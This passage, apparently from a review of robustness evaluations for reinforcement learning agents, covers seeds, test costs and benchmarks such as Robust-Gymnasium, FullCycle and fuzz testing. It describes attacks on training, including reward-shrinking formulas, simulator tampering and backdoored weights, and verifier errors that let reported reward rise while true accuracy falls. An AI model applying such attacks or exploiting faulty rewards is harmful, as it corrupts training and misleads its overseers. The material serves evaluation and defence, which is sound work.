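A scoring program can also be wrong without interference. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that errors in grading code tend to produce plausible numbers rather than obvious failures. For example, if an agent ends a conversation in a way that never starts the grader, the missing grade is usually recorded as a failure. *InfraDev* counts faults in its own test software separately. Another useful check is to score policies whose results are already known. A correct scoring program will give −1.5 to a cart that always goes and 0 to one that always waits.

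### Seeds, strengths and worst cases

Training is partly random, and a seed fixes the random events in a run. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different results, so an evaluation with only a few runs may miss a serious failure. If a perturbation ruins one training run in five, the chance that none of n runs is ruined is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for three runs and 33 per cent for five. An evaluation needs 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one ruined run.

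An average can also hide a failure. If four of five carts learn the right policy and the fifth always goes, their average reward is 0.1, which none of them actually receives. Reporting the worst result as well shows that one cart is dangerous.

Variation across training seeds is different from variation across test seeds. Running one policy for 600 episodes gives a precise estimate for that policy but doesn't show how a policy from another training run would perform. Chen and colleagues handle this correctly: they average over the episodes for each training seed, then report the mean and standard deviation across training seeds.

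An evaluation must test perturbations at several strengths because the harm may appear suddenly, as it does when the cart's scoring program misreports more than 80 per cent of collisions. If an attack is strong enough to make the task impossible, as on the narrow bridge in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, we can learn little about the policy or its training from a failure.

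### Checking the origin of software and weights

Perturbed runs are unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger, and developers often train in simulators or on cloud services that other people supply.

To detect tampering like the Daze attack by Rathbun and colleagues, evaluators can replay logged commands in a copy of the simulator from a source they trust. If the original simulator secretly replaced the agent's actions, the replay would produce different states from those in the log. Evaluators should also compare the deployed weights with those that training produced, for example using a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes when the file changes. A matching hash proves only that nobody has altered the file since its publisher computed the hash, so it would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher had already planted.

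### A test plan and its cost

Three stages give 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations: three single stages, three pairs, and all three together. With three strengths and five seeds, the plan requires

7 · 3 · 5 = 105 perturbed training runs

and five clean ones for comparison. The plan raises the strength of all perturbed stages together. Crossing every strength at one stage with every strength at the others would give 4³ − 1 = 63 combinations and 315 runs. Adding a shared-budget version of the four joint combinations to the basic plan would take another 60.

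Fewer combinations remain at test time, because a frozen policy ignores the reward. Evaluators need to perturb only the observations, only the actions, or both:

3 · 3 · 5 = 45 evaluations of the five cleanly trained policies

An agent that reads its rewards in context still needs to be tested under all seven combinations, which takes 105 evaluations. In either case, each of the 105 policies from perturbed training also needs at least one clean test.

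With random noise, each evaluation of forty 1,000-step episodes takes 40,000 steps, just over 1 per cent of the 3 million that Gu and colleagues used to train one PPO agent. A learned adversary requires more computation because it has to train against the policy. If it takes as long to train as the agent did, the 45 evaluations require as much computation as 45 more training runs.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a table of training times for a standard robust algorithm, which gives a rough idea of the total time required. The table assumes one run at a time.

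| Task | One run | 110 training runs | With 45 learned adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 minutes | 4 days | 5 days |
| Humanoid | 1 hour 40 minutes | 8 days | 11 days |
| Seaquest (Atari) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 24 days | 34 days |

These costs are manageable for research tasks, and several machines can share the work. The plan becomes unaffordable if one run takes weeks.

A much larger set of tests can take less computation if it leaves out perturbed rewards. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers 82,620 experiments on teams of agents, from 5 seeds, 18 tasks, 34 algorithm settings and 27 test conditions. The conditions apply to finished policies, so the study needed only 5 · 18 · 34 = 3,060 trained teams. They include perturbed observations, actions and environments but not perturbed rewards. Perturbing rewards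 would have required new training for each reward condition.

### What to cut when training is expensive

The pairs and the lower strengths can wait. Evaluators can start with clean training, each stage alone, and all three stages together, using only the highest strength. With five seeds this takes 25 runs, 20 of them perturbed. They then calculate

extra loss = loss with all three − sum of the three single losses

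For the cart with three faults, the single losses are all 0 and the joint loss is 2, so the extra loss is 2. The evaluators would then test the three pairs of faults, which takes 15 more runs, and find that the sensor and reward faults together cause it. If the extra loss is close to 0, they can skip the pairs, with some risk, because one pair could do extra harm while another offsets it.

The results at the highest perturbation strength also help to choose which strength to test next. If the policy performs as well as it does without perturbation, lower strengths are probably safe too. If it learns nothing, the task may have become impossible, and a middle strength will be more informative.

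Running fewer seeds is riskier because it makes occasional collapses easier to miss. A sensible exception is a condition whose first two runs both collapse, since three more runs will add little.

Evaluators can also substitute a smaller task or model, but at least a few runs should use the real system because the results may not transfer. For example, the same reward noise slowed one language model's learning and ruined another's. Evaluators may leave out a whole stage if the threat model rules out faults there, provided they say so. An independent score and a comparison of weights take few resources compared with a training run, so there is seldom a good reason to omit either.

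### Which requirements existing evaluations meet

No published evaluation among the main candidates meets all seven requirements. Robust-Gymnasium (Gu and colleagues) is the broadest software for perturbing signals. *FullCycle* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) attacks three parts of training, separately and together. RoAd-RL (Mohan and colleagues) perturbs only the observations of trained policies. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) searches for situations in which a trained policy fails. Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for reporting verifier errors.

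| Requirement | Gu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model per stage | All stages | Partly | Observations only | Starting conditions only | Rewards only |
| Training and after | Both | Training only | After only | After only | Mainly training |
| Single and joint | Software only | No pairs or common budget | No | No | No |
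| Adaptive adversaries | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, after repairs | Partly |
| Independent true reward | Yes, in simulation | Yes | Task's own reward | Yes, counts crashes | Yes |
| Seeds, strengths, worst case | Seeds and strengths | No | Strengths, test seeds | Repeated searches | Seeds |
| Origin checks | No | No | No | No | Partly |

RoAd-RL's strengths are that it tests five perturbation sizes and measures poor outcomes, such as the average return over the worst episodes. But Mohan and colleagues' main results are averages, and they test only one trained agent per algorithm and task, using three seeds to vary the test episodes.

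### Robust-Gymnasium

The benchmark has more than sixty tasks, which involve walking robots, mazes, robot arms and teams of agents, among others. Users choose a task, a stage to disturb, and how often the disturbance occurs. They can disturb several stages at once, but Gu and colleagues disturbed one at a time in their experiments. They present the results as learning curves, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

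- *Observations and actions.* They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to one or the other on HalfCheetah. PPO's performance fell as the noise grew, and fell most when the noise was present only in testing.
- *Rewards.* Noise in the rewards, like noise in the observations and actions, lowered the performance of two algorithms that trained a pair of agents to control one HalfCheetah together. Disturbing only one of the two agents did less harm.
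- *Environment.* Changing gravity and wind on Ant, or the lengths of Hopper's torso and foot, substantially reduced the performance of OMPO, an algorithm designed for such changes.

When noise is present in both training and testing, a poor result could mean that the noise impaired learning or only that it disrupted the agent's behaviour during the test. Testing without noise after noisy training separates these effects. Gu and colleagues ran this test with noisy rewards on HalfCheetah, under the label "post-training attack", and found that PPO agents trained with noisy rewards sometimes did better in the clean environment than those trained without noise.

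Some disturbances also helped PCRPO, an algorithm that maximises reward while limiting a safety cost, such as a penalty for moving too fast. When Gu and colleagues added noise to the actions or the observed safety cost on Walker2d, PCRPO's performance improved, while a similar algorithm, CRPO, quickly got worse. Disturbing the observations made both algorithms perform worse.

These results suggest that suitable disturbance during training can improve performance. The noise may have made the agents explore more, as the adversary did in Tessler and colleagues' experiments. The improvement may also be due to chance, since the single-agent experiments used only three seeds. The results are not evidence that faulty rewards are harmless in general, because the reward noise averaged zero, unlike the errors of the cart's scoring program.

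The benchmark's language-model adversary harmed PPO on Ant more than uniform noise did, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. But the adversary is instructed to "slightly revise" the state to improve robustness, not to minimise the reward, and it is not given the policy. It is therefore a poor substitute for an adversary trained against the policy.

### FullCycle

Ma and colleagues trained three versions of DQN to drive on a simulated motorway. Their observation attack uses FGSM. Their "action" attack places stationary vehicles on the road, which changes the environment, not the agent's actions, so the experiment does not test the effect of a faulty motor.

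The reward attack applies whenever a reward r equals or exceeds the highest so far in the episode, r_max. It replaces r with (2 − ε) · r_max − r, where ε sets the strength. Because the algorithm first updates r_max to r, the result is simply

(2 − ε) · r − r = (1 − ε) · r

so the attack shrinks the best rewards by a fixed share. The table gives the percentage of training episodes that the agent completed without a collision or an unreasonable action.

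| Attack during training | DQN | Double DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| Reward | 34.9 | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| "Action" (obstacles) | 13.0 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Observation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The success rate was lowest under the joint attack, but the observation attack alone had already reduced it to almost zero. Average episode length reverses the order, since DQN's episodes lasted 15.5 steps under the observation attack and 21.9 under all three. Because the evaluation didn't test pairs of attacks or give the attacks a shared budget, the results can't show how they interact.

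All these figures come from episodes under attack. Ma and colleagues did not test the resulting policies in a clean environment, so the damage might disappear when the attack stops. They also give no results for different seeds or attack strengths. Their main contribution was to attack several parts of training in one experiment, which few others have done.

### Fuzz testing

Fuzz testing, a method from software engineering, feeds a program many varied inputs to make it fail. For a reinforcement learning agent, an input is usually a starting state or a scene, which in a driving task could include the route, the weather and the positions of other cars. The observations, actions and rewards passed between agent and environment stay correct.

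Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers against random testing on three frozen agents. They gave each method 12 hours per agent and repeated every search five times. To exclude impossible scenes, they counted a crash only if a second, more robust policy succeeded in the same scene.

On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground, a fuzzer called MDPFuzz found 11,945 crashes and random testing found 8,026. Three of the five fuzzers found fewer than 1,100, mainly because their calculations left less time for running tests. Different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so a search with one method that finds no failures is weak evidence that a policy has none.

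They then retrained the BipedalWalker agent on the crashes from each method and searched again. The table shows how many crashes three of the methods found before and after:

| Crashes used for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,399 | 8,952 | 2,418 |
| From MDPFuzz | 3,927 | 7,203 | 983 |
| From QDFuzz | 5,062 | 11,702 | 1,414 |
| From CureFuzz | 6,502 | 11,291 | 1,023 |
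| From SeqDivFuzz | 3,629 | 8,353 | 496 |

Retraining the agent on the crashes that QDFuzz found reduced the number QDFuzz found afterwards by 42 per cent, but increased the number MDPFuzz found by 31 per cent. A developer who tested the retrained agent with only QDFuzz would have judged the repair a success. Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number that every method found, even though there were only 85 of them, so the number of crashes a method finds is a poor guide to how useful they are for repair.

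Kang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, because the training would have taken over a month. That decision was reasonable, but it leaves open whether repairs help on the task closest to real use.

### Reporting verifier errors

The protocol by Gupta and Joshi covers the reward stage of language-model training in far more detail than the other four evaluations. It asks researchers to publish:

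- the verifier's version and settings, and separately those of the program that grades the final model;
- its rates of false positives and false negatives on the model's own answers, at the start and end of training;
- an independent, trusted reward alongside the training reward;
- results for the best and final versions of the model, with the variation between runs;
- tests on more than one family of models, and comparisons with random rewards and rewards for format alone.

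An evaluation has to account for the checker's settings, because four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were equivalent to the correct one. It also has to measure reward errors during training as well as before it. In one run that used the model's own majority answer as the answer key, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the reported reward kept rising.

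The protocol also includes reporting results on individual problems. Three models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent, even though their average success rate at the first attempt stayed level or rose.

Auditing answer keys and filtering training data help to check origins, but the protocol doesn't include false observations or altered actions. It also measures the errors a verifier already makes, so it doesn't show how much worse training would go if the verifier made more. Researchers would have to add errors deliberately to find out, as Egashira and colleagues did with their keywords.
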